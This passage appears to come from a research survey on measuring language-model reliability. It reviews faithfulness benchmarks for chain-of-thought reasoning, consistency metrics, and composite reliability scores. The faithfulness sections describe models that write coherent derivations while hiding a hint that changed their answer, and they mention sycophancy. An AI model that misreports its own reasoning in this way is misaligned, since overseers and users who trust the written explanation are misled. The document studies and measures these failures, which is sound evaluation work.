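*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human judgement instead of edits to identify unfaithful reasoning. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The researchers then compared eleven detection methods using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a method catches most of the unfaithful chains with few false alarms. Language models acting as judges generally did best. One judge scored 78 on Llama 3.1 8B's logic answers, where random guessing scored 35, but 42 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's algebra, where guessing scored 14.

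The experts, like the judges, could not see the models' computation. They looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, which is the kind of assessment Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. About 58% of the unfaithful chains were "spurious reasoning chains", meaning they contained gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. An accurate record of bad reasoning could easily end up in that category. Judge models look for much the same signs in the same text, so some of their lead over the other methods comes from how the chains were labelled.

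Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed the released data and found that 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer. (The counts in the original paper give 52%.) Answer correctness alone predicted the unfaithful label with an AUROC of 0.70. None of the metrics did better, but a GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.78. Among wrong answers alone, the judge's AUROC fell to 0.68 and no metric was detectably better than chance.

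One metric tended to rate unfaithful chains of thought as more faithful than faithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.35. It removes steps from the chain and treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model able to solve the problem fills in the missing step, while a rationalisation no longer supports the answer without it. The ARC Easy results were ambiguous for much the same reason. Errors in the experts' labels could instead explain the reversal, but it also appeared in a separate set of hinted responses, which the researchers labelled by whether the hint had changed the answer.

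### Tasks that reveal the steps

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks whose output reveals intermediate steps the model must have carried out, so they didn't have to rely on expert judgement. Their benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a set of responses to questions that each come with a misleading hint. The set includes only responses that end in the hinted answer. A model is unlikely to match the hint by chance on an obscure factual question, so the hint almost certainly influenced the answer, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it. Of the 1,016 chains of thought in the paper's evaluation set, 87.5% were unfaithful.

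Most of the metrics that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested on BonaFide performed close to chance, and they got worse as the chains of thought got longer. The best AUROC was 0.70 for a whole chain and 0.59 for individual steps, achieved by different metrics. Neither metric worked well across settings, and both required a lot of computation.

This is stronger evidence against the metrics than either of the earlier benchmarks, because it doesn't rely on a reader's impression or on a successful edit. However, it covers only a narrow range of tasks. Most reasoning leaves no such trace in the answer, and a metric might do better or worse on that reasoning.

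### Training on one metric and measuring the others

If several metrics measure the same thing, training a model to do well on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this on three small models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one metric and trained the model on the highest-scoring chain. In half of the runs, they also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained models on the other metrics.

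Four of the metrics work by damaging the chain of thought. Training on one of these raised another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no systematic effect, about 36 of each 72 would have risen. The link to the unlearning test was more consistent, since training on a damage metric raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning score raised the other metrics in 47 of 55.

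Training models on one metric sometimes lowered their score on another. When the researchers trained models on the inserted-mistake test, the paraphrase score fell in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because the inserted-mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while the paraphrase test rewards it for keeping the same answer. Ideally, a model's answer would respond to changes in meaning but not in wording, and training on one test alone doesn't teach it the difference.

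The gains were small, averaging 0.01 to 0.02 on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. On the science questions, accuracy also rose by 6 to 8 points, which may have raised several scores at once. Accuracy hardly changed on the logic questions, so it can't explain the results there.

It's less clear that the models became more faithful. In one example, a model had chosen a spa trip as the healthy option while arguing that spas might not improve health much. After training, it said that rest is good for health. The new explanation supports the answer better, but it may not describe more accurately how the model chose. Sun and colleagues set out to measure whether the metrics agree under training, not whether they are valid.

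### One property or several

Researchers interpret these disagreements in two ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude in their title that the metrics measure faithfulness poorly. Young and Sun and colleagues think that "faithfulness" covers several related properties, in which case two metrics can disagree without either being faulty.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three such properties. P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer.

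- Sufficiency: the chain of thought is enough to predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

A model's written reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. If the answer is fixed before the model starts writing, the text may be sufficient but not necessary. If the model uses its written steps but also relies on a hint it never mentions, the text is necessary but not complete.

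Jia and colleagues tested their metrics on cases where two models had changed their answers after a hint. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. One metric, KL-Nec, hides the chain of thought from the model and measures how far the answer's probabilities shift. It clearly separated the two models but ranked them in the wrong order, with a larger shift for the DeepSeek model. The researchers treat this as a bias in the metric. The difference could also be real, since acknowledging a hint has more to do with completeness than with necessity, and a model might do better on one and worse on the other. Two models are too few to tell. A metric unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly, so the other metrics' success is weak evidence too.

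Work on models' internal activations also suggests that faithfulness is several properties rather than one. Wang and colleagues measured how much the concepts active with and without reasoning overlapped, and how much removing the shared concepts affected the answer. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was also above the median only 54% of the time, against a baseline of about 50%.

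So there are probably several properties, but that doesn't make the existing metrics valid. Someone who defends the dots test as a sound measure of a narrower property still has to name that property and explain why the score went from 0.82 to 0.28 between two models. Researchers would need to validate each metric separately, on cases where they know whether the property it is meant to measure is present. Until then, reporting that a model "acknowledged the professor in 54% of the cases where the answer switched" is more useful than reporting that it was "54% faithful".

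### When the reasoning never names the hint

The dispute matters most for hint tests, which produce the most widely quoted rates. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Besides the repeated sampling described earlier, they ran two other tests on responses that had failed the hint test. Replacing the chain of thought with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and 60% in one. At least half of the eligible chains from Llama 3.2 3B passed the unlearning test.

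They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Part of the effect passed through the reasoning even when the text never mentioned the hint. In the train example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to miscount the last part of the journey, and the miscount might then produce the answer of 135 minutes, just as the written steps suggest.

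The results from the other tests are weak evidence, because those tests are unreliable themselves. In Zaman and Srivastava's own study of edited models, a version of the dots test scored below 0.5 in four of its eight results. The mediation result is harder to dismiss. One possible reply uses Jia and colleagues' requirement of completeness. If a hint changes the answer and its influence is missing from the text, the text is incomplete and therefore not faithful. This reply works well when the written reasoning points to one answer and the model gives another, but less well for the train example. There, the text leaves out only the reason for the miscount. Anyone who read the miscount could predict 135 without seeing the hint, so by the formula nothing may be missing.

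Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. That seems right, but the omission can still mislead. Angdembay and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B answered an algebra question incorrectly with E. When given a hint pointing to the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Someone checking the algebra wouldn't need to know about the hint, but a teacher who took the derivation as evidence that the model could solve the problem unaided would be mistaken, because it had just failed to.

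## Consistency across runs, wordings and related questions

Llama 3.1 8B answered the algebra question with E, then with B once the hint was added. An evaluator can see that those answers differ without an answer key or access to the model's activations, so consistency is often easier to measure than calibration or faithfulness. But some agreement happens by chance, and an evaluator who doesn't allow for it will overrate the model's consistency.

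| What the evaluator varies | What the evaluator compares | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | Whether two runs both succeed or both fail | 50% if success and failure are equally likely, otherwise more |
| The wording | Results for the original and the paraphrase | The agreement between two runs of the original |
| The question, by asking logically related ones | Whether the answers fit together | 50% for a statement and its negation, 75% for three pairwise choices |
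| The model's role, from author to judge | Whether the verdict fits the instructions for the output | 50% for a yes-or-no verdict, 1/m for a choice among m options |

The usual correction is (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance), which has the same form as Cohen's kappa.

### Repeated runs

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent. Evaluators use three main measures, each averaged over all the tasks:

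- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k runs
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed
- outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time

In practice p is unknown. If a task has n runs and c successes, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

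where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these estimates are valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. An agent that has cancelled a booking can't fairly attempt the same cancellation again until someone resets the database.

The two agents from the start of the report, both 60% accurate, show how much the measures can differ. Over five runs, the agent called Fixed here solves the same 60% of tasks every time. The other, Erratic, solves each task three times out of five.

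| Agent | Accuracy (pass@1) | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Erratic | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

Erratic's outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Erratic scores higher than Fixed on pass@5 and lower on pass^5. A programmer with an automatic test that identifies working code might prefer Erratic, since one success in five attempts is enough. An airline whose agent handles each refund request once would usually prefer Fixed because its failures are predictable.

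Erratic's pass^5 is zero partly because of how it is estimated, since the estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. If Erratic's true probability of success is 0.6, it will succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of business tasks, avoided these zeros by using (c/n)^k with 20 runs per task. That estimate gives 0.078 here, but on average it is too high.

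Another shortcut for estimating pass^k is to raise the average accuracy to the power k. For Fixed, this gives 0.078 instead of the correct 0.6. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when runs share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the shortcut never overestimates pass^k and can badly underestimate it. A large gap between the estimate and the true pass^k suggests that the runs are not independent draws with a single success rate.

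*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests models on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three attempts but only 31% all three times. In another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded. Its outcome consistency on those 18 would be 1, the maximum, so the measure should be reported with accuracy.

Agents can also reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare every pair of runs on the types of action the agent took and the order in which it took them. For order, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the average across pairs from 1. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. For resources such as time and money, they divide the standard deviation across runs by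 the mean, average this ratio over the types of resource and take exp(−average ratio), which equals 1 when resource use doesn't vary between runs.

### What a few runs can show

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, often from a single run. One run per task gives no information about consistency, and even an estimate from five runs overstates it.

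If an evaluator runs a task K times and observes a success rate of p̂, the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/K. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The second term only inflates the score. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task will score 0.2 on average, although its true outcome consistency is 0. If Erratic has a 0.6 chance of success on each run, some tasks will show two successes and others four or five, and its expected score is 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23. Rabanser and colleagues use this formula with five runs, so their scores are somewhat too high, especially for the least consistent agents.

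Counting how many pairs of runs agree removes the inflation. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Correcting this for a chance level of 50% gives exactly (2p − 1)², so the expected score is the same for any number of runs. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten pairs agree, and the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. The original formula gives 0.36.

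Like Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score, outcome consistency depends on accuracy, even with unlimited runs. Let A be the average of p over the tasks. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so

outcome consistency ≥ (2A − 1)²

At 60% accuracy the minimum outcome consistency is 0.04, and at 95% it is 0.81. An agent with 95% accuracy will therefore look consistent even if its failures are completely unpredictable. The minimum is also 0.81 at 5% accuracy, which may be why some models Rabanser and colleagues tested were more consistent on harder tasks. The researchers themselves suggest that those models were failing consistently. An agent that goes from never solving a set of tasks to solving each one half the time has improved, but its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.

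Subtracting the minimum gives a fairer comparison:

(outcome consistency − (2A − 1)²) / (1 − (2A − 1)²) = Var(p) / (A(1 − A))

Here Var(p) is the variance of the success probability across tasks. The adjusted score is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from differences between runs. It also equals the chance-corrected agreement between two runs, where chance means succeeding on every task at the agent's average rate. The Fixed agent scores 1, and an agent with the same success probability on every task scores 0, whatever their accuracy. The score depends on the mix of tasks and, like the Brier skill score, is unstable when accuracy is near 0 or 1.

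Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the same split to calculate the uncertainty in average accuracy. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a larger population and runs each K times, the variance of the average is

(Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)/K) / M

With 100 tasks and one run each, the accuracy estimate for each 60% agent has a standard error of about 0.049. Five runs per task reduce Erratic's to about 0.022 but leave Fixed's at 0.049, because repeating a task gives no new information about an agent that always does the same thing. To measure Fixed's accuracy more precisely, the evaluator needs more tasks.

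### Reworded questions

A paraphrase test changes the wording of a request and keeps its meaning. From their five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote, Rabanser and colleagues calculated

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original wording, 1)

This ratio can miss a lot of inconsistency. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 6 with the original wording and tasks 5 to 10 with the paraphrase, its accuracy is 60% both times and its robustness is a perfect 1, although the result changed on eight of the ten tasks.

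Comparing results task by task would reveal those changes, but some of them would have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. Two runs of Erratic on identical wording agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If its results on an original and a paraphrase also agree 52% of the time, the paraphrase has had no detectable effect. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the original wording as well, and count only the disagreement beyond that between repeated runs as sensitivity to wording.

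*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. It uses McNemar's test to compare how many tasks enter and leave the "every run" group when conditions change. If 12 tasks leave and 3 enter, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The test detects only a net shift, so it would show no change in the ten-task example, where four tasks leave and four enter.

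Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but varied widely in how well they handled paraphrased tasks. Most frontier models lost little accuracy when τ-bench tasks were paraphrased, but several did much worse on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks that involve web research. Their explanation is that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on GAIA it can start the agent on a different search. This is plausible, but a paraphrase can also slightly change a task's meaning, so a different answer may be correct.

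### Logically related questions

Some questions constrain each other's answers. If a model says "yes" to "Is this contract valid?", it should say "no" to "Is this contract invalid?" A model that answered at random would pass this check half the time. One that said "yes" to everything would always fail, giving a chance-corrected score of −1, but it could look perfectly consistent to an evaluator who asked only the original question.

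*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a model's probability forecasts are consistent with each other. The model gives the probability of an event P, the probability of Q if P happens, and the probability of both. The third should equal the product of the first two. If a model gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its forecasts conflict, because 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3, not 0.4.

The paper measures the conflict by imagining a trader who bets against the model. The trader chooses three coherent forecasts that would score higher than the model's by the same amount whatever happens. With logarithmic scoring, where a forecast earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the paper's formulas give about 0.63, 0.56 and 0.35. These score 0.011 higher than the model's forecasts whether both events happen, only P happens or P doesn't happen. That guaranteed gain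 is the inconsistency score, which would be zero if the model's forecasts were coherent.

The check doesn't need an answer key, so it works for events that haven't happened yet. But a forecaster who said 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 about every pair of events would pass without knowing anything about them. Rounding and variation between runs can produce small violations, so evaluators need to decide how large a gain counts as a contradiction.

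Rankings should be transitive, so a model that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Comparing three answers in pairs can produce eight outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge choosing at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. The chance of at least one cycle rises to 62.5% with four answers and 88% with five. Violation rates for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. *TrustJudge* (2025) used sets of four and five because sets of three didn't distinguish well enough between models.

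The choice of denominator also affects transitivity scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judged long answers. It excludes a set of three answers as untestable if the first two choices don't form a chain, for example when B beats both A and C. A random judge would violate transitivity in 50% of the remaining sets, compared with 25% of all sets. With the 50% baseline, the chance-corrected scores would be about 0.91, 0.76 and 0.69.

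The order of the options can also create or remove an inconsistency in a model's choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models to compare violations of different moral principles. In one set of comparisons, Llama 4's choices formed a consistent ranking when the situations were in their original order but included a cycle when the two situations in each pair swapped places.

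Many of these failures involve options that are nearly equal. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models judge which of two texts was easier for students, and compared the results with teachers' judgments. When swapping the order of the texts changed the verdict, the pair was usually a close one. Gemma-3-4B could hardly choose between texts of similar difficulty, but its judgments of clearly different texts were enough to produce a ranking about as good as those of much more consistent models. The paper also defends some apparent inconsistencies. A model may reasonably find A and B too close to call, and likewise B and C, but still see a difference between A and C.

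### A model judging its own output

Many automated systems have a model check its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether a model applies a concept the same way when writing as when judging what it wrote. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the edited question. In another, it lists attributes of an example, then says whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then judged that the line did not have all of those attributes.

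The study covered ten models, 491 concepts and 3,951 test cases, and used the chance correction given above. Average scores across models ranged from −0.08 on one written-reasoning test to 0.91 on a test in which models listed attributes that an example lacked. Mistral Large scored 0.64 on producing valid examples of a concept and −0.44 on producing invalid ones. A tendency to approve whatever it was shown could explain that gap, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this from consistent use of a concept.

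They also reran 200 cases five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result for their case. With five yes-or-no results, at least three must match, and coin flips would average 69%, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.75.

A model that passes these tests may still be wrong, because it can misuse a concept in the same way when writing and when judging. In the same paper, the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more known clinical mistakes.

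### Consistent errors

Taking the most frequent of several answers is a common way to improve accuracy, but it backfires when the most probable answer is wrong. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) analyses this case. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote is then wrong 68% of the time with five runs, 79% with 15 and 98% with 101. More samples make the vote more stable, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

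The right answer usually wins a large vote if it is more probable than any single wrong answer. Mouzouni's summary puts the dividing line at a 50% chance of a right answer, which is too strict. A right answer with a probability of 40% will still win most large votes if the other 60% is spread over several wrong answers, none of them above 30%.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Checking for disagreement between runs would therefore miss a greater share of the larger models' errors.

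The team then tested several ways of detecting errors, including one that samples many answers and measures how widely their meanings vary. This method's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The drop follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors are the ones that don't vary. The more informative result is that methods that didn't rely on sampling, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

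Checking answers with a second model helped more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a classifier that used another model's activations improved detection in every setting the researchers tested. However, these models are old, and Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which frontier models often made the same mistakes. Checking one current model with another may therefore be less effective.

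Consistency can also hide poor calibration. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates on topics from floods to restaurant recommendations. The models chose one of seven phrases, such as "very likely", to describe how likely the event was, and one of another seven to describe how certain the prediction was. The study repeated each task ten times and measured consistency as the share of pairs of answers that matched. It did not subtract chance agreement, which would be 1/7 for a model that picked phrases at random.

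GPT-5.4 had a perfect consistency score of 1. Calibration here measures whether stronger phrases go with larger numbers, not whether confidence matches accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on calibration for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". A model that used one such phrase for everything would be perfectly consistent, but the phrase would convey no information.

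The 0.37 may exaggerate GPT-5.4's difficulty. The calibration score penalises models for leaving phrases unused, and under one version of the penalty, a model that used only two of the seven phrases in perfect order would score 0.36. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the models against the variance of the estimates, but this was still far below its score for likelihood. For most models, a higher temperature slightly improved calibration and considerably reduced consistency, so choosing settings for consistency alone could make the descriptions less informative.

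### Legitimate variation and training for consistency

Some variation is useful. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and that an agent that can take several routes may cope better with obstacles. They suggest leaving out consistency measures that conflict with the system's purpose. An answer should also change when relevant facts change, for example when the price of a recommended flight doubles.

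Any consistency measure therefore depends on a judgment about which differences ought to matter. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make that judgment explicit and propose using it to train models. They define a relation R between inputs, such as "these questions mean the same", and a relation S that the outputs should then satisfy, such as "these answers are equivalent". A function φ is −1 if R holds and S doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Training would maximise

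ordinary objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Ordinary training assesses one response at a time, so it can't directly penalise a contradiction between two responses that each look reasonable. By choosing different relations, a developer could target sensitivity to paraphrases, contradictions between facts, or sycophancy, where an answer changes to suit the user's opinion. The relation can allow legitimate variation too, for example by requiring the same answer only from users who share the same stated preferences.

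Pres and colleagues also treat faithfulness as consistency between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. The earlier loan test checks for this by changing the applicant's income. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to such tests still applies, because a model could learn to give reasons that predict its decisions without describing how it reached them. Such reasons would still help an applicant who wanted to know what to change. Calibration fits the framework less well. Pres and colleagues list it as another form of self-consistency but acknowledge that it requires outside information about which answers are right.

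One objection is that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers, so the paper proposes combining consistency with training that rewards helpful answers. Another is that too much consistency might make a model rigid on tasks that depend on context. The paper treats the extent of this problem as an open question. It aims to remove specific inconsistencies that cause harm, rather than make models perfectly consistent.

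Consistent errors are a harder problem for the proposal. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, training it to agree with itself could easily make it settle on that answer, since nothing in φ favours the right one. The ordinary objective would have to correct the error, which it can do only where reliable answers or rewards are available. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models built to study such failures.

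## How several measures are combined into one score

Reliability measures use different scales, so an evaluator can't just add them up. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 is good, but an AUROC of 0.05 is terrible, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. To build a composite score, the evaluator has to choose the components, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. Every step involves a judgment about which failures matter and how much, so two careful evaluators with the same records can recommend different models.

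### The four steps

A combined score counts only the failures that its components measure. A company whose staff read every answer may not mind if a model's answers vary between runs, but one that sends answers straight to customers probably will. Adding a component that seems reasonable can also make the score worse. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) combined several measures of output quality, and the composite agreed with a reference measure less closely than the best single evaluator did. One component, which measured how well the output matched the query, correlated negatively with the reference.

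Rescaling affects how much a difference on one measure changes the combined score, so it can change which model ranks first. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Shah and Sharma (2026) scored four coding models on how many bugs they fixed, how maintainable and secure their code was, and how fast they generated it. They first rescaled speed with the min–max formula, (value − lowest)/(highest − lowest), which gives the slowest model 0 and the fastest 1 however close their speeds are. The other three measures had not been stretched in this way, so speed dominated the average, and the model that fixed the fewest bugs (15%) came first. Shah and Sharma then divided each speed by the fastest one instead. This gave the slowest model 0.24 for speed, and a different model came first by 0.727 to 0.722.

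Weights determine how large a gain in one component must be to offset a loss in another. A component that hardly varies across models can't affect the ranking much, whatever its weight, so equal weights don't give components equal influence. In Shah and Sharma's index, maintainability and security each varied by less than 0.05 across the models, while speed varied by 0.76. With equal weights, the model that fixed the most bugs (40%) came last because it was the slowest. Giving bug-fixing half of the weight raised that model only to a tie for second.

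The last step is to combine the components, and the rule used determines whether a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The table compares two invented models on three components.

| Combining rule | Uneven (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | Even (0.68, 0.68, 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Harmonic mean (3 divided by the sum of 1/score) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
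| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Uneven scores higher than Even under the arithmetic mean, because its two high scores compensate for the low one. Even scores higher under the other rules. Suppose Uneven's 0.3 is for robustness to rewording. A company that sends the model requests in a fixed format could reasonably choose Uneven, but Even would suit a public chatbot better, because people write to it in their own words.

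Uneven has the higher arithmetic mean only if the weight on its weak component is below 0.367, and equal weights already put that weight at 0.333. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) discusses measuring this kind of fragility by the share of all possible weightings that lead to the same result. Uneven scores higher under about 60% of them. The paper's own, more general measure also gives credit to weightings that produce a similar ranking.

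### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, proposed a Composite Reliability Score (CRS) and applied it to ten open models on five question-answering datasets. It has three components:

- Calibration: C = max(0, 1 − ECE/ECE_max), where ECE_max is the largest ECE among the models tested.
- Robustness: R = 1 − (average drop in accuracy)/(average accuracy on the original questions). The drop comes from adding typos, paraphrasing the questions by machine translation, and swapping key words for synonyms chosen to mislead the model.
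- Uncertainty: U = (AUROC − 0.5)/0.5, which turns guessing into 0 and perfect discrimination into 1.

The total is the arithmetic mean, CRS = (C + R + U)/3. Salla and colleagues consider models that score 0.8 or more highly reliable and suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. They say models scoring from 0.6 to 0.8 need human oversight, and those scoring lower are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

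The table lists their published components and totals, along with two recalculations. The first averages the published components. The second keeps the published R but calculates C and U from the ECEs and AUROCs reported elsewhere in the paper.

| Model | C | R | U | Published CRS | Mean of C, R and U | Recalculated from ECE and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
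| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
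| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Seven of the ten published totals match the mean of their components. The three lowest totals exceed that mean, by 0.05 for Mistral-7B, 0.19 for LLaMA-3-7B and 0.21 for Falcon-7B. Correcting them leaves the order of the models unchanged but moves Mistral-7B from the middle tier to the bottom one.

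The calibration components are a bigger problem because they don't follow from the paper's formula. Mistral-8x22B has an ECE of 0.031, half of the largest ECE, 0.062, so its C should be 0.50, but it is 0.91 in the table. According to the paper, the CRS uses predictions corrected for overconfidence, but even the best corrected ECE reported for this model, 0.025, would give a C of only 0.60. In the last column, no model reaches the top tier, half fall into the bottom one, and two pairs of neighbouring models swap places.

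The robustness figures are also hard to reconcile. Salla and colleagues report that Mistral-8x22B and DeepSeek R1 lost 6–7% on the altered questions, but their R values of 0.78 and 0.76 mean they lost more than a fifth of their accuracy. Both can be true only if the 6–7% is in percentage points and the models answered about 30% of the original questions correctly.

Even with correct arithmetic, the calibration formula always gives the worst-calibrated model in the test a C of zero, however small its error. Falcon-7B gets zero for an ECE of 0.062, a gap of only about six percentage points. If an eleventh model with an ECE of 0.5 joined the test, Falcon-7B's C would rise to 0.88 and its corrected CRS would rise from 0.31 to 0.60. Salla and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring to the worst model can exaggerate small gaps. This anchoring also makes fixed deployment tiers hard to defend, since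 a model's tier depends on which other models the evaluator included.

They checked two other sets of weights and report that the top three and bottom three models kept their order. The tiers are less stable. With weights of 0.2 for calibration, 0.5 for robustness and 0.3 for uncertainty, Mistral-8x22B, the only model in the top tier, scores 0.79 based on its published components and drops out of that tier.

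The study did not compare the tiers with the errors models made in use, so it offers no evidence that a model scoring 0.81 needs little supervision. The formula also leaves out accuracy. A model that answered 10% of questions correctly could score close to 1 if its confidence was high only for its correct answers and rewording the questions didn't affect it. Such a model might be useful to someone who can discard the other 90%, but it could hardly work with minimal supervision on tasks where it can't decline to answer.

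### The Princeton reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, group twelve metrics into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Mean of outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action metrics averaged first |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | 1 − Brier score |
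| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats and interfaces, reworded requests | Mean of the three |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, how severe the violations are | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × their average severity) |

The overall score leaves out safety:

overall = (consistency + predictability + robustness)/3

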